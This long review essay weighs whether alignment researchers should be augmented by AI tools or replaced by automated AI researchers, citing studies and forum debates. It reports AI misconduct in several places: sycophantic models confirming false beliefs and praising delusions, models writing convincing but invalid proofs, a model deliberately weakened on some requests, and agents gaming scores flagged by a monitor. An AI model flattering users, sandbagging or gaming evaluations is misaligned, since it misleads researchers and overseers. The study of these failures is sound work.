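Some of the loss may be in effort rather than skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment with 354 people in which one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available and then lost it without warning. On three further problems, this group did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked alone throughout. Twelve problems are unlikely to make someone forget fractions, so the group had more likely got used to quick answers or resented losing the help.

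Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers, whose work is closer to that of empirical alignment researchers. They gave 52 people two tasks with a programming library new to all of them. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The largest gap was in finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to supervise a model. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been chance.

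The screen recordings show a possible reason. People without AI ran into more errors, and resolving them probably taught them how the library worked. People with AI used it in six ways.

| How people used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
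| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have learned more regardless of how they used it. Still, the two larger groups among the good learners only matched people without AI, so their way of working avoided the loss without producing a clear gain. Shen and Tamkin also cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI let consultants with no technical background do data science. Wiles and colleagues called the AI an "exoskeleton" because the consultants lost the ability when they no longer had the tool.

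A language model can teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who received mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. The learners still had to solve the problems themselves, so how a person uses a model seems to matter more than whether they use one.

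All this evidence comes from people learning something new, usually within an hour or a few lessons. An experienced researcher who has a model write routine code may lose a skill she no longer needs but keep what she learns from the model's critiques of her work. janus claims a lasting gain of this kind from working with GPT-3, since the intuitions remained after the sessions ended. An experiment could test for such gains by having half of a group of researchers work with a model for three months and half without, then giving everyone a new problem to work on alone. Nobody has reported such an experiment with alignment researchers.

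### Half a standard deviation against seven

Even a lasting gain from software might be small compared with what biological methods could achieve. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as TsviBT, wants many people to be seven standard deviations above the average in intelligence, and his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* ranks software near the bottom. He writes that choosing or editing the genes of future children "is the way that will work". The methods he calls weak include brain training, good sleep, drugs meant to improve thinking, and a "software exobrain", meaning programs that take over some of a person's thinking.

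The overview opens with a table comparing the methods, but Benson-Tilsen warns repeatedly that he made up its numbers, so his reasons deserve more weight. He groups text editors and search engines with mathematical proof and the culture of good research groups as ways to support thinking. Their common problem, he argues, is that human thinking is the central activity and nobody can see or understand it, so people can't analyse it, share improvements or find its faults as they can with a program. What helps one person also depends on circumstances that the tool's builder doesn't control. Genetic methods avoid this problem because they copy what already works in clever people, without anyone having to know why it works.

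His estimate for genetic selection is a gain of at least 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 IQ points. The experiments with generative AI found an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations, but this was in performance on particular tasks with the tool in hand. An equal gain in general intelligence would be 8 IQ points. If everyone alive gained that much permanently, and ability followed a bell curve, the expected number of people more than seven standard deviations above today's average would rise about 38 times and still be less than one. The genetic estimate also falls short of his goal. With a gain of 3.3 standard deviations, only about one in 9,000 of the children would reach seven if their abilities varied as much as other people's.

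Several readers disagreed with Benson-Tilsen. One thought software exobrains were not so much weak as already in use, since conscientious people who keep good digital notes get perhaps 80% of the benefit. Another reported that ChatGPT let them program more complicated projects, because they could hand over parts of the problem and keep the rest in memory. That person can do more than they could alone, which may count as enhancement, but this has no bearing on the highest level of insight anyone can reach, which Benson-Tilsen wants to raise. A third reader expected computers to help most with memory and calculation, and much less with critical thinking or philosophy.

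Others questioned whether anyone needs a method that adds seven standard deviations. One reader argued that if people gained two, many more of them could work on the next improvement. Benson-Tilsen replied that an adult who suddenly became that much smarter would still need perhaps ten years to master a new field and contribute to it.

He has not ruled out software for adults altogether. When asked how to build it, he said the builder would first have to become very good at observing their own thinking, especially the parts that are hard to put into words. Next, they would have to think well enough to produce technical research that others recognise as strong. Only then could they work out which of their thought processes software might have sped up.

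## Who steers the joint work, and who benefits from the tools?

A tool that makes researchers more capable can still do more harm than good. Dupuis's case for cyborgism holds only if the person's preferences alone steer the joint thinking and alignment research gains more from the tools than capabilities research does. Readers questioned both conditions as soon as the proposal appeared in 2023.

### Choosing and steering

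One reader objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of. Dupuis agreed that this was important, but asked whether cyborgs were more worrying than other systems that keep a person involved. His whole aim was to build systems in which the person stays fully in control, so he also needed a way to recognise control. The reader thought a clean, well-understood interface would help, but admitted that this was a lot to ask given how companies develop AI.

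A researcher who can reject anything the model writes may still not steer the work, because she may never learn that there were other options. Suppose 90% of a model's continuations favour one view of a problem. If she reads five of them, she has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing only that view. Reading 20 lowers the chance to 12%, but if 99% of the continuations favour that view, the chance after reading 20 is 82%.

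Dupuis pictured thinking as a path of small steps, which the person nudges at critical points. Another reader made a similar point about this picture, arguing that steering also happens within the steps the model contributes, because the characters in its text sometimes pursue goals and the text it learned from is full of human values. The reader therefore thought the claim that the person steers held an important truth but was false without qualification. The reader still expected cyborgism to strengthen human agency for at least a decade, and wanted people to investigate that belief because so much depended on it.

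Dupuis's proposal gives part of an answer, which is that a base model does not deliberately make less accurate predictions to push a text in some direction. But Dupuis acknowledges that training also rewards the model for computations that help with later words, so it may be working out what comes much further on. Its training text can also give it a slant without giving it a goal. One reader's example was a model that writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" when nobody has asked for such a character. Dupuis had treated offensive output mainly as a public relations problem for companies, but the reader saw in it a false picture of the world, which matters to researchers too.

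Another reply suggested that a cyborg is more likely to fail by developing goals that neither partner had at the start than through a struggle for power. For instance, a researcher might keep the passages that excite her, and the model would continue in the same style. After a hundred rounds, they could have a grand theory that she would never have set out to write. She would have trouble noticing the drift because she had approved every step.

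### When agreement looks like evidence

Conversations with a flattering model can drift in the same way. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that even a perfectly rational person can become surer of an idea without getting any closer to the truth. The person has seen some data d₀, forms a hypothesis h* and mentions it to a chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example d₁ that it has chosen to fit h*, and the person treats it as independent evidence. Averaged over the hypotheses the person might have mentioned and the examples that might have come back,

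average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

In other words, the conversation adds no information on average. But each individual becomes more confident in whatever they happened to say.

For example, suppose a researcher thinks a narrow rule and a broad rule are equally likely. An example drawn from the narrow rule always fits that rule, while one drawn from the broad rule fits the narrow rule only 10% of the time. If she mentions the narrow rule and gets back an example that fits it, her confidence in it rises from 50% to 91%, and after three such examples it reaches 99.9%. If she had mentioned the broad rule, she would probably have become certain of that rule instead.

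Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of an old psychological puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 their guess and how sure they were, and the chatbot showed them another sequence. The researchers assigned the chatbot's behavior at random.

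| The chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show even numbers from a random list | 29.5% |
| Show sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Show sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% |
| Run the task, with no advice on choosing sequences | 5.9% |

People did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with the one told to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. Chance could explain the difference between confirming and contradicting sequences, but not the much larger gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot, although that gap came from an exploratory comparison. The confidence results are weaker because 16% of people in the random group left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

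The puzzle took about five minutes, and confirming examples are especially bad at revealing its rule. But conceptual alignment research has the same structure. If a researcher thinks that having a goal means returning some quantity to a fixed value, and she asks a model for examples, she will get thermostats and body temperature. She would learn more by asking for a varied list of things that people describe as having goals, without telling the model her definition, and then checking the definition against the list.

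The mathematics assumes only that the examples depend on what the person said, so it also applies to base models, which nobody has trained to please users. If a researcher opens a document with a confident statement of her theory, a good predictor will continue it with material that fits the theory. She can use Loom to start another document in which the theory is wrong, but she has to think of doing so.

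Tuned assistants also flatter users. Batista and Griffiths cite tests by Wang and colleagues on seven model families, in which a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led the models to agree with a wrong belief 64% of the time on average. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 forum posts by people who had described a quarrel and been judged in the wrong by other users. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

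Eight hundred people then discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed their actions or did not. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers 9% higher. Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made little difference to the effect, so a researcher should not assume that knowing about flattery protects her. A quarrel is also like a conceptual argument in that no experiment will settle who is right.

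People's preferences make the problem harder to correct. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users who talked to an objective assistant gave it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering version. Ratings of an ordinary assistant did not differ significantly from those of the flattering ones. Developers who tune a research assistant on user approval may therefore train away the objections its users need most.

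### Proofs that look right

Flattery affects how a researcher judges her own ideas, and a related problem is model work that looks correct but isn't. Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, describes asking models for proofs and getting plausible arguments that assumed, somewhere in the middle, what they were supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while. OpenAI's o1 seemed better in that its proofs looked more convincing and he took longer to find the flaws.

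This surprised him because he would have expected a model fluent in established mathematics to write mostly valid steps and fail to reach the conclusion. Instead, the models reached the conclusion by invalid steps, which suggested to him that training had favoured being convincing over being correct when the two conflicted.

Demski discusses a scenario from Wentworth in which "slop", meaning plausible but poor AI output that takes little effort to produce, does more damage than a scheming AI would. A company asks its AI how to align a superintelligence and gets a method that looks fine. The company can't test the method without building the superintelligence, so it goes ahead, and the method fails. One commenter replied that people hardly need AI to make this mistake, since human arguments alone have already convinced some of them that they have solved alignment.

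Demski's fallback for proofs was to ask for a version a computer can check, as Lorell later did with Lean. For definitions and informal arguments, the risk depends on how well the reader can find flaws.

### Immersion, sleep and delusions

Some of the earliest warnings came from people who liked the method. In a comment on the cyborgism proposal, a reader who had once used version-control software to track branching texts described losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops noticing the game controller. In that state, a cruel remark by a generated character hurts, and the model can produce any remark that has some probability. It will also continue a despairing train of thought. The reader had lost sleep, found it unpleasant to be exhausted while immersed in the model's inventions, and eventually stopped.

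janus knew the state and had designed interfaces to encourage it, on the principle that a good interface should be invisible. This is hard to reconcile with keeping the person in control. An interface that makes the model's text feel like the user's own thinking also makes it harder to notice when an idea came from the model. janus's answer was that seeing many continuations at once breaks part of the spell, because each one is visibly just one of many things the model could have written. A chat with a single stable character lacks this protection. janus still thought that only psychologically resilient people should work this way.

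In 2025 the press began to report people developing delusions during long conversations, mostly with ChatGPT. A forum post, *on chatgpt psychosis and llm sycophancy*, collects the events and warns against reading too much into them. It cites an estimate that ChatGPT has 122 million daily users. If one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode in a given year, about 12,000 of those users would have one even if ChatGPT were harmless. Journalists also like such stories, and some people who publicise them want to slow AI down or fear for their jobs as therapists.

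According to the post, the flattery is nonetheless real. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was so agreeable that it praised people with obvious delusions for stopping their medication, and the company had to withdraw it. The post also gives a cause that has little to do with flattery. Many users mistake elaborate output for a discovery because they can't tell a program's real features from text that imitates them, such as an invented web search or a made-up confidence score.

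Batista and Griffiths offer their result as an explanation of how conversations lasting days could cause delusions, since a person who keeps receiving examples that agree with them can become very sure of something false. But neither their five-minute experiment nor news reports can show how often this happens.

People who used models heavily were already arguing about the danger before the press covered it. According to the forum post's timeline, the researcher David Dalrymple advised people in November 2024 to consider ending all contact with models released after that September. Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, suggested using models only when several people were present or reading along. His suggestion suits research well, because a colleague who has not spent the week in the conversation can judge the result afresh. Later, one forum user claimed that everyone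 who talks a lot about their long conversations with models loses the ability to think critically. Another asked whether the first user was just remembering the people who fit the theory, and nobody in the exchange had data.

People lose sleep over coding agents as well as over conversations with base models. *Agent Psychosis* (Ronacher, 2026) describes an "agent coding addiction" among programmers who direct many agents at once: "It feels good, we barely sleep, we build amazing things." Empirical alignment researchers now use coding agents too.

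### How help for alignment can speed up capabilities

Even if a researcher stays in control, her tools may help the wrong work. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment needs another 20 years of research and dangerous AI needs 10. A tool that doubles the speed of both reduces these to 10 and 5, and dangerous AI still comes first. Alignment finishes first only if

speed-up of alignment ÷ speed-up of capabilities > years alignment needs ÷ years dangerous AI needs

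which here means that the tool has to speed up alignment more than twice as much. If it makes alignment 1.2 times as fast and capabilities research twice as fast, the two take 16.7 and 5 years. These numbers are invented, but for anyone who believes alignment is behind, they show why a tool that helps everyone equally isn't enough.

Dupuis describes two ways cyborgism could fail this test. One is that making a model more useful tends to make it more of an agent. He compares this to improving a missile. An engineer can refine its shape and the launcher's aim, but can't predict every gust of wind, so beyond a certain accuracy the missile needs a computer that corrects its course. Moving each bit of goal-directed behaviour from the person into the machine improves the machine and eventually makes it an agent, even if nobody used reinforcement learning to build it.

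Cyborgs also produce a record of human steering. Every time a researcher picks one continuation and rejects four, she creates an example of good judgement that someone could use to train a program to choose for her. Dupuis expected people to find training such a program very tempting, because it would save effort and let a team do far more work. His plan to fine-tune models on records of people thinking with them would collect the same data.

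The other route is that capabilities researchers start using the tools. Dupuis called this the weakest point of the proposal. He saw some hope that a tool for careful argument would help alignment more, because alignment research is wordier and more philosophical, while capabilities research relies more on trial and error with quick feedback. But he noted that if capabilities researchers get by with little understanding of how intelligence works, they might also have a lot to gain from thinking better.

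He considered mild precautions, such as giving no public demonstrations and avoiding tools that work straight out of the box. If those were not enough, the group would keep important parts secret, restrict access, or abandon a line of work. These barriers are probably least effective for the best tools. A tool that is hard to learn deters alignment researchers as well as everyone else. Striking results attract attention, and outsiders can infer from the results alone that such a tool is possible.

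Wider use makes secrecy harder too. If each user has a 2% chance per year of passing on the method, the chance of a leak within a year is 18% with ten users and 87% with a hundred. Keeping the group at ten makes a leak less likely but limits how much the tool can help the field.

### A legitimate strategy with a catch

*Take 2* (Steiner, 2022) defended tool building two months before the cyborgism proposal and raised the same worry. Steiner had long thought that tools for building friendly AI were possible in principle but would not really help, and that people would reach friendly AI faster by working out directly what they want from AI. He changed his mind when he realised that useful research tools need not resemble an artificial general intelligence that wants to help. If people could build and trust such an agent, he argued, they should skip the tools. But idea generators, better autocompletion,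 literature search and coding assistants could transform intellectual work without being such agents, so it made sense for some people to direct them towards alignment.

But everyone else wants these tools too, and advancing the technology brings it to them sooner, even if the builders never share their model. Steiner thought popular tools might help people make philosophical progress and bring about a short age of enlightenment. He considered it much more likely that they would favour engineering over philosophy across society, speeding everything up and making it harder for people to react.

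Demski's experience in 2024 fitted that forecast. When a model wrote bad code, he could keep pointing out the faults until the code worked. But when he asked about technical alignment, he wrote in *LLMs for Alignment Research*, "I just get garbage." The contrast puzzled him because the tasks seemed similar, both turning a description in ordinary language into a formal one. A lack of training data and the greater difficulty of mathematical philosophy seemed to explain it only partly. He concluded that developers should make models more useful for safety research than for capabilities research, and treat this as a safety measure in its own right.

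A footnote offers a less worrying explanation. Models help beginners more than experts, so Demski may have found them less useful for alignment research than for programming only because he is better at alignment research. A newcomer to alignment might have found the same answers useful. A commenter added that many people who work on safety spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning or mathematics, where the models already helped.

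In 2026, "garbage" no longer fairly describes the experiments and proofs that models produce for alignment. But novel theory, the part Demski cared about, has changed least, as Lorell's experience shows. The pattern is similar in physics. A commenter on *Theoretical Physics Slop* who had spent months with GPT Pro said it had improved dramatically within a year but still lacked originality and tended to guess at mathematics instead of calculating.

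The tools therefore now help most with empirical alignment research and most capabilities research. People who believe that conceptual work determines how fast alignment progresses have the most reason to worry about tools that speed up everything else.

### Would more reliable models change the balance?

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski proposed that safety researchers work on making models more truthful and coherent, and share the results with the leading companies. He imagines a technique that makes a model apply what it knows in one context to every other relevant context. In his scenario, if the inventors keep the technique secret, a model two years later argues persuasively for inadequate safety measures and people adopt them. Publishing it speeds up progress, but the model then assesses its own safety proposals honestly.

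The dispute that followed was about whether this helps alignment at all. One critic argued that a model that produces slop is simply a weak model, and that understanding complicated subjects correctly is the main ability AI still lacks before it becomes dangerous. On this view, an advance that brings helpful models forward by a day also brings dangerous ones forward by a day. If alignment researchers only wanted better models, the critic added, they could get them by waiting six months. A more sympathetic reader imagined a trade in which safety-related abilities arrive three days earlier and dangerous ones only one day earlier.

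Demski accepted that such work would probably speed up capabilities, but thought that comparing two speeds left out how many mistakes people make on the way. He compared AI developers to a reckless teenager who keeps running near cliffs. Magic shoes would make the teenager run faster, but would also improve their reactions and judgement. He also pointed out that a company can quickly check whether a change improves its model now, but not what it will do in the long run. A sloppy model could therefore help with capabilities while misleading its developers about safety.

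Demski's argument depends on whether developers would listen to their models. A model that says "I don't know" instead of inventing a solution improves safety only if the company then waits. Demski conceded that it would be a bad idea to share almost any such insight with the leading companies if they would proceed whatever their own AI concluded.

### After everyone has an assistant

The spread of commercial assistants weakens the arguments both for and against building special tools for alignment researchers. Capabilities and alignment researchers alike already have coding agents, literature search and a model to discuss ideas with, so another version from a small alignment group would give either of them little. Demski made a similar argument about the risk in 2024, reasoning that people were already gambling on GPT-4's safety by using it widely, so careful use of it for alignment added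 little risk.

The best remaining case is for tools that do something general assistants don't and that capabilities researchers would hardly want. One commenter's example was LessWrong's JargonBot, which helps safety research slightly and has almost no chance of making AI dangerous sooner. The curated library of alignment texts is similar. But capabilities researchers would very much want a better agent for running training experiments, whoever builds it and for whatever purpose.

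A company can also change the balance by restricting its general model. The AI blogger Willison (2026) pointed to a passage in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the passage, the company had made Claude less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that prepare and run large training runs, because recent models can speed up their own development. This reverses Demski's proposal, since it makes the model worse for capabilities work instead of better for safety.

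Such a restriction can also affect alignment researchers who train models themselves. Willison warns in the post's heading that if Claude stops helping, "you'll never know". A researcher would then mistake a deliberately weak answer for a sign that an idea had failed. The restriction also leaves open who keeps the full benefit. Willison quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argued that if a company has the best model and wants AI to slow down, it should stop its own staff from using that model. Two months later, by Anthropic's own count, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development.

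## Should alignment researchers be augmented or replaced?

The main alternative to making alignment researchers more capable is to have AI systems do the research. In 2022 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, argued that people only need to build a "minimal viable product", an AI system that does alignment research better than they can and is aligned well enough for them to use it. That system would then find better ways to align its successors, so people wouldn't have to solve the alignment problem once and for all.

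OpenAI published a similar plan the same year. The company intended to train models on human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and finally train models to do alignment research. Such a model needs human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and OpenAI expected a narrower system to be easier to align than an AGI. In 2023 the company made building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher its explicit goal.

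OpenAI acknowledged two weak points in the 2022 plan. The least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use, which is close to Dupuis's worry about agents. Lessons from current models might also stop applying if capabilities rose suddenly. According to one forum response, six steps would all have to succeed, and OpenAI had adequately described only the first, building the assistant. The company had not explained how it would decide when a more powerful assistant was safe to build, or how it would shift effort from capabilities research to alignment.

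Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, gave the idea qualified support. He thought getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly. But he saw several reasons for people to keep working on alignment in the meantime. AI systems might become dangerous before they are any good at alignment. Some research has to happen in sequence, so a large effort later can't make up for a late start. If the problem has no solution, it is better to find out early. And people who are good at alignment know what to look for when they judge a machine's work. This last reason means augmentation can also help OpenAI's plan, since a tool that improves researchers' judgement makes them better supervisors.

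### Is it easier to judge a proposal than to write one?

The plan relies on people recognising good alignment research that they could not have produced. In the discussion of Leike's proposal, Wentworth denied that they can. He argued that training an AI system to write proposals that reviewers like also rewards proposals that fool them.

Another participant put this into invented numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible texts look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would actually work. For a text drawn at random from the promising ones,

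P(works | looks promising) = 2¹⁰⁰ ÷ 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰

In Ashby's terms, someone still has to supply 100 bits of selection, and the reviewer's impression can't supply any of them.

Christiano replied that the same objection would apply to human researchers, whose proposals also have to look promising to other people. Wentworth answered that a person who writes a proposal can observe the reasoning behind it, and so has more than the finished text as a reason to trust it. They also disagreed about how much effort reviewers could put into an evaluation. Christiano thought that once an evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics, doing good work soon becomes easier than faking it. Leike doubted that people could reject every bad proposal unaided, but was fairly optimistic about people who had AI systems to point out flaws.

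The history of cryptography suggests that learning to judge work can be harder than producing it. One participant guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took about a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning which attacks a good cipher must withstand. Christiano still considered a good cipher easier to recognise than to invent. Both can be right, because an expert may easily recognise good work even if the field took decades to learn how. Alignment researchers are still learning how to judge work in their field.

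### Automating the checkable work first

Carlsmith starts by comparing two routes to an aligned superintelligence. In the first, people work out how to build it by themselves. In the second, they build AI systems that safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, then get those systems' help with the rest. Building the human-level researcher should be no harder than building the superintelligence, so if the first route is possible, the second is too. The second may also work where the first fails, and it is probably faster.

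He proposes to address the problem of judging research by automating it in a particular order. People can evaluate a piece of research by examining the result or the process that produced it. They usually have some evidence about a human colleague's process, such as a record of honest effort, but with an AI system they have to learn how its behaviour on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't.

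Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first, where test results and sometimes proofs expose bad work. The automated researchers would then run many experiments on supervision. They could test whether a debate between two AI systems helps a judge find the truth, look for signs of deception inside networks, and study when good behaviour on easy tasks predicts good behaviour on hard ones. People would use the best of these methods to supervise conceptual research.

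The argument relies on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that building the first trustworthy automated researcher doesn't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't check, and Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about this. The second is that supervision methods tested on checkable questions also work on philosophical ones. He notes that a huge team of ordinary online workers might be unable to judge new research in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. Alignment experts could be in the same position when they read research beyond their own level, although he thinks judging work at the level of top experts is substantially easier.

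Alignment research may still need people after automated researchers reach human level. Carlsmith separates that milestone from "hand-off", when people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. Before hand-off, the automated process might run without waiting for people, who would check the results and intervene if they found a problem. He also expects practical obstacles, because alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work to train on. Even if the automated researchers are excellent, companies may not leave enough time for the research. If no amount of human-level research is enough, he would fall back on never building superintelligence or on enhancing human minds, for example by emulating whole brains.

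### Can people train a better judge than themselves?

Joshua Clymer calls the objection about judging "garbage-in, garbage-out" in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). The objection is that people who don't know how to make powerful AI safe will reward answers that repeat their own mistakes. They will be like spectators watching two experts argue at length, finding both sides reasonable and unable to tell which is right.

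Clymer replies that graders can reward good habits of inquiry without knowing the answers. They would score how an agent updates on evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. To keep graders from rewarding agreement with their own views, developers would choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinion, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Developers would also train several agents under slightly different conditions and combine their advice. They could then test the method by withholding all data from after 2020 and checking whether the agents make superhuman forecasts or rediscover key results. The agents only need to reach better conclusions than people would.

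That test would be most informative in fields where everyone now agrees on the key results. In conceptual alignment research, people still disagree about which ideas since 2020 were right, so the test would again depend on the graders' opinions.

The proposal also requires the agents to mostly do their jobs in earnest, even as their research becomes too complex for people to follow. Clymer hopes they would monitor and correct one another. A critic in the comments objected that ranking agents by how well they seem to reason takes as much time and expertise as ranking their conclusions. The critic also thought Clymer had overlooked many kinds of agents between the earnest and the scheming, including those whose aims shift with their surroundings. Clymer answered that human institutions contain such people too and still tend to improve over time. The critic replied that most groups of people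 assigned to solve alignment would eventually drift into doing something else.

They also disagreed about what the research has to produce. A defender of Clymer's approach estimated that AI systems able to complete week-long machine-learning tasks could make safety work 5 to 10 times as fast, even if they had no interesting ideas. The critic replied that real progress requires a person to gain a deep understanding of intelligence and agency, and that such tasks are probably not most of the work needed to gain it. By Amdahl's law, the tasks must make up at least 80% of the work for a fivefold speedup and at least 90% for a tenfold one. The critic thought either speedup would require more than 90%, because researchers often need to know the details of an experiment to learn anything from it.

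The defender thought that ordinary experiments, done very well and in huge numbers, might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%, even without deep understanding. The critic doubted this because the individual safety measures would tend to succeed or fail together.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives further reasons why people might trust a convincing but wrong safety assessment, as in Wentworth's slop scenario. Agents make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers may not look for them. Agents with the same weights and training data may also all make the same mistake. If four tests each miss a misaligned system 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four will miss it once in 10,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared false assumption makes all four fail, the risk is about 5%, which is 500 times as high.

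How much augmentation matters depends largely on whether a person has to understand the solution to alignment. If a person does, an agent's discovery is useful only once a researcher has learned from it, and tools that help researchers think are part of the main work. If it is enough to verify that AI systems are not badly misaligned, people could leave most of the understanding to those systems. The two commenters offered no experiment that would settle the question.

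### What agents achieve when they have a score to improve

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the task of training a strong model with only a weak model's supervision. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at best 0.23 of the performance gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

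The comparison favoured the agents, which could invent methods and submit unlimited attempts for scoring. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on a production-scale model, the improvement was within noise. The agents also found shortcuts. On mathematics problems, for instance, one noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which made the weak model's supervision unnecessary.

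The August 2026 experiment against ten known alignment failures used a stricter design. For each failure, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. Agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test data. For each benchmark b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

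closed(b) = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method scores 0.6 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, its ordinary average is 0.4 but its geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

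For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison between agents and people as a direct contest, because the people could not see a result and try again. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while people submitted only about four ideas per failure. Even if all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed measurement noise, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The held-out tests are better evidence that the methods worked, because the agents never optimised for them.

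The finding that human ideas did not help the agents bears more directly on augmentation. It comes from comparing 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In the earlier weak-to-strong experiment, giving each agent a different starting direction had helped considerably, because agents without one soon converged on a few methods. The later agents had a newer model and a shared literature survey, either of which might explain the change. But both experiments provided guidance only at the start, so neither tested whether it would help to have a researcher read the results each day and redirect the work.

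A monitoring program that read the agents' reasoning and actions flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from cheating. However, they note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best solution used about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on Petri audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is a small-scale version of the arrangement Leike's plan calls for. The result covers only the ten failures, and Sonnet had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the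 final score.

### What agents achieve without a score

A month earlier, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had tested an agent on open questions that have no score to optimize. They gave the agent, which was based on Claude Opus 4.8, the central question from each of two unpublished papers, so it could not look up the answers. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for graphics processors. The papers' authors, who had spent months on their own question, then graded the agent's work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

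One question was about the structure and control of language-model personas, and David Africa, whose forecast about formalisation appears earlier, was among the graders. The other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, so the engineering was not the problem. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

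The agents then gave up those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the personas study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were not good enough, and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. But these reviews mixed the fatal objections with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent went back to look for a better approach, although both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

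A more persistent agent might do better, but Kirgis and colleagues found similar faults when they repeated the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work. Several of the lead researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because of the company's restrictions on frontier AI research. The rejections are credible evidence about these two attempts, but they are little help in estimating how often a newer agent would succeed.

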